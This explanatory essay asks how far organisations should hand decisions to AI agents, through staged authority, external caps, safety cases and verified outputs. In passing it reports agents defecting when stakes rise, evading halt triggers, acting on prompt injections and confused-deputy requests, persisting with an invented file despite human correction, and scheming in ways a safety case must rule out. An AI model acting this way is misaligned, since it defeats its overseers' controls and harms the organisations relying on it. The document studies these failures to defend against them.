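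Governments then replace civil servants and soldiers with AI models, one office at a time. Each replacement may speed up decisions and reduce petty corruption. But a benefits officer who thinks a new rule is cruel can interpret it generously or complain to her superiors, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials who rely on obedient models no longer have to worry about such resistance. If most tax revenue also comes from AI companies' profits instead of wages, a government loses less by neglecting its residents. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

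Competition makes it hard to stop handing decisions to models, because a firm or country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that does not. The usual checks also weaken together. Companies that gain from automation can use the profits to influence politicians, and politicians may increasingly ask models which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Citizens could end up with excellent public services but little say over them. In the worst case, they would be unable to secure even basic necessities.

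The comparison with rentier states is the closest thing to direct evidence here, and it is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government loses one kind of dependence on its citizens. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once. The later steps of the argument also require AI to replace most human work, so they do not follow from today's deployments alone.

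The strongest published reply is probably *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety website Alignment Forum. Its writer accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that people would still own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Ministers and company heads would want to keep their power and could ask truthful AI advisers how to do so. The writer therefore thinks all of humanity would lose control only if the systems were *misaligned*, meaning that they did not pursue what their users wanted. If the systems were aligned, a few people would hold the power instead. The writer guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even be an improvement, since people are often selfish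 and incompetent.

This reply is persuasive about presidents and chief executives, but much less so about everyone else. A tenant who has lost all influence over the housing office gains little from knowing that a minister still has some, and the writer concedes that most people could lose power in this way. *Also very rough response*, a comment on the reply, disputes the point about alignment too. It argues that the problem can arise even if models are aligned in the ordinary sense, meaning that they reliably do what their developers want.

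Other critics think the argument leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise notes that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Scholars and writers offered a small example of resistance when they sued over the humanities grants and won. But they won before a human judge, helped by emails and testimony from the people involved, and a more automated government might leave fewer people to question.

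Keeping the state entirely manual also has risks. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry that governments could use advanced AI to control their citizens, but also that they could become too weak because private groups use it better. They recommend mixed arrangements with meaningful human oversight. For example, a tax office that refused all automation while companies used agents to find loopholes would not protect the public's control over taxation.

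### What these writers would not hand over

Public Citizen takes the strictest position, opposing any use of AI in rulemaking. Ascher would let models research, draft and argue the other side, but never make the final decision on any matter. He is sceptical of DOGE's and the Transportation Department's plans, and of any proposal to automate the vast majority of a rulemaking task. Citron's concern for discretion implies keeping a person involved wherever a policy calls for judgement about an individual. The Federation of American Scientists wants state leaders to ask whether a system is appropriate at all before asking how to introduce it. Among public functions, Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about policing, military force, and making and interpreting law.

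Together, these positions would allow only people to decide what a binding rule requires, refuse or withdraw something a person depends on, hear appeals, and use force. People could still use a model to prepare for any of these, except perhaps the use of force, provided they could reach a different conclusion than the model's and explain it.

The two arguments apply differently to private business. The legitimacy argument has little bearing on how a grocer orders tomatoes or an investor trades their own shares, because neither involves public power. The argument about lasting control does apply, since Kulveit and colleagues count supply chains and investment among the decisions that companies will feel pressure to hand over. But they do not identify a particular order or trade that a person has to approve, and many businesses would consider it unrealistic to approve every one. The danger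 they describe comes from the total of all the decisions handed over, which no single company can see or control.

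## The view that authority should be widened in steps, within fixed limits

A food wholesaler that places 200 orders a day cannot have a manager study each one, and most don't warrant it. Some engineers and public bodies would therefore let an agent act alone, at first only on small matters, with external limits on what it can do at every stage. These limits contain the damage even when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

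*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes the problem that this approach could solve. In conventional risk management, an assessor approves a list of activities beforehand, but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose agent might do. Assessors won't approve behaviour they cannot describe, so many systems never get past the trial stage. Others are approved only after their owners have narrowed them to routine procedures. One alternative is to treat an agent more like an apprentice and gather evidence of its fitness as it works. Reid and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can punish an AI system or hold it accountable.

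### From shadow running to wider authority

Suppose the wholesaler's orders average $2,000 and occasionally reach $20,000. The wholesaler begins with *shadow running*, in which the agent writes orders that nobody sends while the buyers carry on as usual. Each evening, the company compares the two sets of orders. Where they differ, somebody has to judge which order was better, because the buyers make mistakes too.

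If the agent's true error rate were 0.5%, it would complete 600 independent orders without a mistake only about 5% of the time. A clean run of 600 is therefore decent evidence of a lower rate, and it takes the wholesaler three days. Equally strong evidence that disastrous orders occur less than once in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean orders, or 150 working days. Shadow running also can't show how suppliers would react to the orders, since they never receive them.

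Next the agent sends real orders of up to $500, only to existing suppliers and only where the company can cancel within a day. If daily samples show few errors, the company raises the cap to $5,000, one kind of goods at a time. It also decides beforehand what will return the agent to the previous stage, such as an error rate above 1% in any week, a price three times the usual one, or a new version of the model, since the old version's record no longer counts.

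*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the fullest account of how authority should grow and shrink. Under its system of graduated authority, an agent with a poor or short record faces caps on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record works with minimal intervention. If an agent's record suddenly worsens or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, other software immediately cancels the agent's permissions and any it has passed to other agents.

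This makes the agent's record very important, but the record can mislead. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build up an excellent record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Two thousand good orders for tinned tomatoes are little evidence that an agent can order fresh fish, so the wholesaler promotes its agent separately for each kind of goods. Reid and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an agent behaves well while the sums are small and defects when the stakes are highest. No amount of good conduct at $500 rules this out at $50,000. "Minimal intervention" therefore looks like the weakest part of graduated authority, and the caps should probably stay in place even for an agent with a perfect record.

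### The controls and the failures they address

The wholesaler might use seven controls. The figures are illustrative, and each control leaves something for the others to deal with.

| Control | In the wholesaler's case | Failure it addresses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can order from listed suppliers but cannot add one or change bank details | A hidden instruction on a web page diverts a payment | A bad order to a listed supplier |
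| Spending and position caps | $500,000 a day in total, and no more than a month's stock of anything | A fault repeats the same order thousands of times | Losses below the cap |
| Approval threshold | A buyer approves any order that could lose more than $5,000 | A single expensive mistake | Mistakes that the buyer misses |
| Automatic halt | Ordering stops if a price triples | A fault spreads faster than staff can react | Faults that look like normal business |
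| Action log | Software records each request, reply and order | Nobody can find the cause of a mistake | The mistake itself |
| Agent identifier | Each running copy has its own number, linked to a named buyer | Two copies share a login and nobody knows which one ordered | Suppliers who ignore the number |
| Rollback | The company can cancel an order for 24 hours | Staff notice a mistake the same day | Goods that have already perished |

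How many controls an agent needs depends on what it can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, starts with a list of capabilities, such as searching the web, running code or carrying out business transactions. It links each capability to risks and each risk to controls. Some controls are compulsory, some are standard, and others are for high-risk systems. An agent that only searches can therefore have lighter controls than one that makes payments.

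Capabilities can also be more dangerous together. If an agent reads suppliers' web pages and also makes payments, a prompt injection on one page might trigger a payment. The wholesaler could have one agent, with no power to buy, read the pages and fill in a form with fixed fields for product, quantity and price. A second agent would use the form to place orders.

But splitting the work creates a risk that security engineers call the *confused deputy*. An agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies because the request looks official. Reid and colleagues would have software check the authority for each sensitive action when it happens, and never accept another agent's request as proof of authority. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part needs.

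### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Ordinary trading software provides the best precedent for putting caps outside the program. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders without recording that earlier ones had gone through. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It built up some $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

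The internal account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. A halt at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even allowing for orders already on their way.

Knight's staff did much worse than a working cap would have. An internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

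The SEC adopted its *market access rule*, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price or size. The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot switch them off. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule covers orders whether they come from a language model agent or a formula.

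Knight was already subject to the rule when it lost the money, and in 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under it. The episode is good evidence that a working limit outside the program can contain a fault nobody foresaw, and equally good evidence that a limit can have no effect even when a firm has set it and is legally obliged to enforce it.

### When individual review is worth its cost

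A person's approval costs time, so the wholesaler should ask for it only where it does enough good. On average, reviewing an order pays when:

error rate × loss × reviewer's catch rate > cost of review

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of orders wrong, a wrong order for fresh fish loses $20,000, and a buyer catches 60% of the errors she reviews. Each review is worth 0.005 × $20,000 × 0.6 = $60. If it takes 15 minutes and costs $15, the wholesaler should pay for it. For an order that could lose only $2,000, the same review is worth $6 and still costs $15. A review is worth exactly what it costs when the possible loss is $5,000, so the wholesaler set its approval threshold there.

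If all 200 of a day's orders were of the $2,000 kind, reviewing them would cost $3,000 and save about $1,200. A daily cap is better because it costs very little to run and deals with the most damaging failure, the same mistake repeated many times. However, it won't reduce ordinary errors. One wrong order in 200 would still lose about $2,000 a day, which the company has to accept or find a cheaper way to prevent.

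The loss in the formula is the money the company cannot get back. If a supplier will take back a $20,000 order for a 10% fee, a mistake loses $2,000 and the order does not justify a review. The calculation should therefore include both value and reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues class executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. When reversible work fails, they would let software pass it to another agent automatically. If work that is both critical and irreversible fails, the process should stop or a person should be brought in.

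The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the buyer catches only 10% of errors, reviewing the $20,000 order is worth $10, which is less than the review costs. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing the less important agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. The wholesaler could then use this measured catch rate in the formula.

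Averages can also hide a *tail loss*, a rare and very large loss. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million gives the same $60 as the fish order, but the wholesaler might not survive the loss. A company should not rely on a reviewer who misses 40% of errors to prevent a loss of that size. A hard cap on the order is the better control.

A council can use the formula only if it is willing to put a dollar value on the harm from a wrongful refusal. With the same error rate, catch rate and cost, review would be worth its cost for any refusal that would do more than $5,000 of harm if it were wrong. A tenant who loses her home surely loses more than that. But people who think an official must weigh her evidence regardless of cost would not accept the calculation, because it could have shown that review was not worthwhile.

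### Halting, tracing and undoing

An *automatic halt* is a stop that takes effect without input from the model. It can be applied in stages. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues describe software that first slows agents down and pauses the whole system only if that fails. They would keep the trigger levels secret so that agents cannot adapt to stay just below them. A halt must also reach any agents that the halted one has started, or they may keep placing orders with nobody in charge.

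Stopping can also cause harm. If the wholesaler's agent halts on Friday evening and no buyer can take over, the shops it supplies may have empty shelves on Saturday. An agent that halts after buying one share but before selling another may leave its owner with an unwanted risk. The fallback depends on staff who still know how to do the work, and Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills.

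A log is only useful if it records where information came from. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model referred in mid-2025 to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days looking for it, though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. According to Reid and colleagues, a label showing who had made the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list. An ordering agent could just as easily treat an invented delivery date as fact once it was in the stock database.

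*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a legally responsible person with putting a licence plate on a car. The person's name need not be public, as long as an authorised body can look it up. An identifier for each running copy of an agent could also carry certificates stating which tools the agent can use and how much authority it has. The identifier's value depends on other companies recognising it, whereas tools for overseeing agents and undoing their actions are useful even to the first company that adopts them.

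Undoing an action is much harder once a second organisation is involved. The wholesaler can restore its own database overnight, but it can't take back an order on its own once a supplier has packed it. Reid and colleagues propose a clearance period during which either side can withdraw before a deal becomes final. Chan and colleagues write that sellers may resist this because it makes demand harder to predict. They also see a moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes that are easy to reverse. One answer is to make users pay an insurance premium, or part of the cost, whenever they reverse something. Some harm, such as an injury caused by a robot, can't be reversed.

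### The evidence behind the proposals

None of these four works reports a trial of the whole sequence. Tomašev and colleagues offer a conceptual design, and Chan and colleagues list research directions but say the list is incomplete. Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents and leave testing their controls to future work. Reid and colleagues draw on published studies of how agents fail and on consultations with companies, but they don't prescribe particular controls because the right ones depend on the use.

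Some parts of this approach have a longer history, though they were not designed for language models. Banks reverse fraudulent card payments, and stock exchanges pause trading. Researchers have also measured how limits affect models' stock ordering and simulated market crashes. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the software company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters. This shows that a large retailer finds limited authority workable, but not how often the limits have prevented a loss.

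It is still unclear whether widening authority in steps adds anything to the caps, but a fair test would be relatively simple to design. A company with forty similar warehouses could widen agents' authority in steps at twenty of them, grant the final level immediately at the rest, and compare losses after a year. But forty warehouses might not have a single rare disaster in a year, so the company would learn more about everyday errors than about disasters.

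### Limits set by people who want speed

The people who choose the limits often gain from loosening them. Under the method of Khoo and colleagues, each organisation scores risks from one to five for impact and for likelihood, then sets its own minimum for both. In their example of a research agent, minimums of three for impact and four for likelihood reduce 38 possible risks to 10 that require controls. A manager with a deadline could shorten the list further by raising either minimum. The example's minimums also exclude a risk that scores five for impact but two for likelihood, so a rare catastrophe like Knight Capital's could be left off the list even if everyone acted in good faith.

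Suppliers have similar incentives. Chan and colleagues think AI companies might hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the companies money, such as financial transactions. Robinhood is a partial counterexample. It profits from trading but lets users cap their agents' trades, though users can set the cap high.

Supporters reply that someone who gains nothing from speed should set the limits. Within a company, the finance department could control the cap, with the purchasing department unable to raise it. Across an industry, Tomašev and colleagues want "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, because agents that skip them could otherwise undercut those that don't. The market access rule already works this way for brokers' customers. It worked less well at Knight, where the broker was overseeing its own trading, so somebody also has to test the limits.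 Each month, the wholesaler could try to send an order above the cap to see whether the software blocks it.

### Permissions that only grow

Even sensible limits may loosen over time. Each extension looks small next to the last, and a manager who takes authority away from an agent that seems to be doing well gets complaints about delays. After five years the agent may have powers that nobody would have granted at the start. Robinhood let customers' agents trade options and crypto within about two months of launch. It doesn't monitor those agents, so it probably didn't base the decision on a review of their performance.

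Taking authority back can also fail for technical reasons. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that she meant $10,000 and corrects the figure. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The company then has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

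The usual remedy is to make permissions expire. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. The wholesaler could apply the same idea to its caps, which would return to $500 every quarter unless somebody made a case for the higher figure. Together with a check at the moment of payment, this would deal with most forgotten permissions, but it would do less about dependence on the agent. If the wholesaler has let its buyers go, it can't really return the agent to shadow running, because nobody is left to place the orders. Staged authority therefore resolves the concern about lasting control only if the organisation keeps paying people it seldom needs.

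### Many small wrongs below the cap

Caps don't prevent harm that builds up in small amounts. If the agent overpays by 2% on each of 200 daily orders averaging $2,000, the wholesaler loses $8,000 a day, or about $2 million over 250 working days, even though no single order looks unusual.

In public administration, a spending cap can even be counterproductive. Refusing a housing claim costs the council nothing, so an agent that had reached its daily payment limit could still refuse claims but not grant them. A council would do better to let the agent grant straightforward claims without review, send every proposed refusal to an official, and halt the agent if the share of claims it proposes to refuse is well above or below the officials' usual rate.

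Random checks can find some of the remaining errors, though slowly if the errors are rare. Suppose the council decides about 200 claims a week, and one tenant a week loses her support because the agent mishandles letters about seasonal work. If officials recheck a tenth of the decisions and notice 60% of the errors they see, they will find the first case after about 17 weeks on average. By then about 16 other tenants will have lost support. At that point the log matters more than the cap, because the council can search it for similar letters and reopen those claims, provided it kept the letters and not just the agent's summaries.

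## The view that safety must be argued or proved before use

When an organisation widens an agent's authority in steps, it gathers much of its evidence while the agent is already working. A wholesaler may accept that, because a bad order only costs it money. But some engineers want AI systems that could kill or ruin people to be shown safe before they are used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices do, and that tests alone cannot demonstrate it. People who hold this view want either a written argument that outsiders can challenge or a mathematical proof.

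### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose each order an agent makes has an unknown probability *p* of being disastrous, and the agent makes *n* orders without a disaster. If the orders are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

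After 300 clean orders, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. By the same formula, the wholesaler needs about 30,000 clean orders to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. If one of the 30,000 goes wrong, the bound rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the tester needs roughly 17,000 more clean orders to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

People can easily read too much into a clean safety record. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car that fails exactly that often would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time.

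The formula also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. If the model's supplier replaces it during the wholesaler's 150 days of testing, the count strictly has to start again. The system can also change its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The wholesaler's suppliers might similarly raise their prices once they notice that an agent never haggles.

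Hostile inputs are a bigger problem, because an attacker doesn't choose messages at random. Suppose one message in a million makes an agent pay a stranger. A test with 30,000 random messages has about a 3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a message can keep sending it, and the agent may fail nearly every time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Models that behave differently under test would also invalidate the formula.

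Knowing how a system fits together can reduce the amount of testing it needs. Suppose a dangerous order goes out only if two separate checks both miss it. If each check misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous orders and they fail independently, together they miss fewer than 1 in 10,000. Showing that a check meets the 1 in 100 rate takes only about 300 clean trials. However, two checks that use similar language models might well miss the same orders, and testing each one separately would not reveal this, so somebody has to argue that the checks are independent.

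### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written, structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them. They suit regulators who set a goal and leave each firm to show how it meets that goal, because these regulators don't need a checklist for systems that didn't exist when they wrote the rules.

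A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular place. The writer breaks the claim into smaller, testable ones and explains why together they are enough to support it. The evidence might be test results, design documents or maintenance records. *Defeaters* are reasons the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. The writer has to answer each defeater or admit that it remains open.

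The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and its researchers have sketched several. Some rely on inability (the model can't cause the harm in question) and others on control (safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), listed among the institute's work, also allows for risk that rises after release. The developer must notice the rise and respond before the risk crosses a threshold, and the example assumes that this takes one month.

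Suppose a hospital wants an agent to order gloves, saline and dressings without approval. With human buyers, an essential item runs out about once every two years. The hospital might claim that, with this version of the model, essential items will run out no more often than that over the next six months. A ward runs out only if the agent orders too little, the backup fails to correct the order and an emergency delivery comes too late, so the hospital argues for three smaller claims, one about each of these failures.

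| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent usually orders enough | Three months of unsent orders, compared with the buyers' orders | A flu wave raises demand beyond anything in those months |
| If stock falls below five days' use, ordinary software places a standard order | Engineers make the agent order nothing and check that the standard order goes out | Nurses take saline without scanning it, so the recorded stock is too high |
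| An emergency supplier can deliver within two days | The contract, and four unannounced trial orders | A national shortage empties every supplier at once |

The unscanned saline is probably the most serious problem. The agent and the backup software read the same stock record, so if it shows 40 days' supply when the shelf holds four, neither will order more. Thousands of further test orders against that record would not reveal the error, but a weekly count by hand would.

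The sketch also shows that the hospital can tolerate an agent with a mediocre record if the backup and the emergency supplier are reliable. The safety case should list events that would end it early, such as a new model version or the loss of the emergency supplier.

Some defeaters cannot be resolved. A worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes the possibility that continued use of an agent will change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The case lists this defeater as open and impossible to resolve with more evidence. At the hospital, buyers might gradually forget how to order by hand. A safety case can still succeed with an open defeater, but the hospital's board should know about it before approving the agent.

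### Outside review and "paper safety"

An organisation that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the results of a review by six outsiders, who spent about four person-months on the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that the model did not have both.

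The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly but found large gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools connected to it. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything.

They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Their counter-examples were Knight Capital's runaway trading software and a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither involved concealment. Knight's loss of $460 million is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. The objection matters for ordinary delegation because a hospital agent is much more likely to cause a shortage by mistake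 than through a secret plan.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize safety cases for advanced AI more broadly. In many of them, the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers run tests too, but they must also justify design decisions from the start and keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft is retired. Without that work, a safety case can become *paper safety*, a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided to do. If the hospital wrote its case a week before launch, it would probably be too late to redesign the stock record.

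### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of its most advanced *reinforcement learning* continues. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

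Some of the procedures would make approval harder to get. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from a different team has to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case. These procedures are good remedies for overconfidence in whoever writes the case, but weaker against commercial pressure, since the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI.

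OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its leaders have since proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before any model passes a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify who would enforce this.

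A hospital could not tell from any of these documents whether to let a model handle its ordering. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early statement of the idea, also leaves out companies that build products on another company's model. The hospital could cite OpenAI's case as evidence about the model, but it would have to write its own argument about using the model to order saline.

### Guaranteed safe AI

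Dalrymple and colleagues propose going further than a written argument, with an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. People don't need to understand how the AI system works inside, because its output takes effect only if it passes the verifier's check.

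Suppose, for example, that a language model plans tomorrow's routes for a food wholesaler. The world model contains the stock at each depot and a range of driving times for each leg of a route, say 50 to 80 minutes. Under the specification, no driver may drive for more than nine hours, the usual daily limit in the EU, and no depot may send out stock it doesn't have.

The verifier can be ordinary software that works out the worst case. A six-leg route takes at most eight hours, so it passes. A seven-leg route could take 9 hours 20 minutes, so the verifier rejects it, even though it would take only about 7 hours 35 minutes at the average speed. For each depot, the verifier starts with the opening stock, adds arrivals and subtracts dispatches in order, and rejects the plan if the balance ever falls below zero.

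Finding a cheap plan among millions of possibilities is hard, but checking one takes a fraction of a second, so the wholesaler doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. The check also covers every combination of driving times within the ranges, while a trial run covers only that day's times. A spending cap would still allow a cheap plan that kept a driver on the road for ten hours.

The proof holds only if the world model is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly small errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one leg in 1,000 falls outside its range, this lower bound is about 82% for a plan with 200 legs and about 37% for a plan with 1,000. The true figures may be much higher, since one late van seldom puts its driver over nine hours. But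 the wholesaler still has a reason to verify one day at a time, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest approving systems for limited periods.

A power grid is much harder to verify because nobody can list all the states it might be in. Engineers sometimes use a *Lyapunov function*, a number calculated from the system's state that keeps falling until the system returns to normal, much as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. If engineers can show that such a function exists for a certain range of disturbances, they have proved that the grid will settle after any disturbance in that range. Finding the function can be very difficult, but checking it is easier, so one approach is to have AI systems search for it and a small, trusted program check the result.

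### What ARIA has changed

Safeguarded AI, a research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024, aims to make such proofs practical. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that would let only verified outputs through. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the specialised machine learning this needed.

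It dropped that part in November 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than at the start, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected nobody. Nora Ammann, the current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the money had moved to open-source tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

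The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. In late 2025 the leading candidate was a firewall with a proof of correctness, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. It would help keep intruders out of a grid, but it would not show that an AI system can safely balance supply and demand. Ammann lists grid management, stock control and drug supply chains among the possible applications, and expects to move into such fields as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves limited time to demonstrate these applications.

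There is better evidence that proofs can protect ordinary software. In an earlier American military programme called HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Those components had a relatively clear definition of correct behaviour. The same is partly true of a power grid, but not of many public decisions.

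### When people dispute the specification

Nearly everyone can agree that a depot cannot send out stock it doesn't have, but agreeing on what makes benefits decisions fair is much harder. Suppose a council's agent handles 1,000 claims from tenants with steady jobs, of whom 800 qualify, and 1,000 from tenants with seasonal work, of whom 500 qualify. In both groups, it approves 90% of those who qualify and refuses 90% of those who don't.

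The agent wrongly refuses 10% of qualified tenants in each group, but its refusals are less reliable for tenants with steady jobs. It refuses 260 of them, including 80 who qualify, so about 31% of those refusals are wrong. It refuses 500 seasonal workers, including 50 who qualify, so 10% of those refusals are wrong. The council can make refusals equally reliable only by letting the agent's error rates differ between the groups. Software could check either standard of fairness if the council knew who really qualified, but the council would still have to choose between them.

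A stable market is no easier to specify. Software could enforce a rule that no share may fall by more than 10% in a day. But if a company turns out to have invented its profits, a fall of 60% may be correct, and the rule would prevent some investors from selling.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally settle such criteria by collective deliberation. Ammann treats this as an open research problem, and her programme includes research on how to gather and combine the preferences of the people affected. Even if nobody can prove that a system meets a written specification, a tenants' association can read it and object to it, which it can't do with a choice hidden in a model's parameters.

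### Incomplete specifications and inaccurate models

Critics argue that even an undisputed specification leaves things out. A plan could respect every driver's hours and every stock balance, yet deliver milk to a school after it has closed. A system that searches hard for the cheapest plan will tend to find such omissions, because ignoring an unwritten requirement often saves money. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, writing that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a capable system optimises against it. If the hospital specified only that saline must never run out, its agent could order so much that it fills the corridors and expires before use.

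Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can spread into decisions and persist when the system updates. A model that predicts a hospital's demand correctly on 360 days of the year might be wrong on the five worst days of a flu wave, when the prediction matters most.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the ranges of driving times do. They add that software can compare the model with events as they happen and hand over to a simple backup system if the two diverge. Research on models learned from data has also made some progress. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to work in which the error of a learned model can be measured, though the paper is largely a proposal for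 future research.

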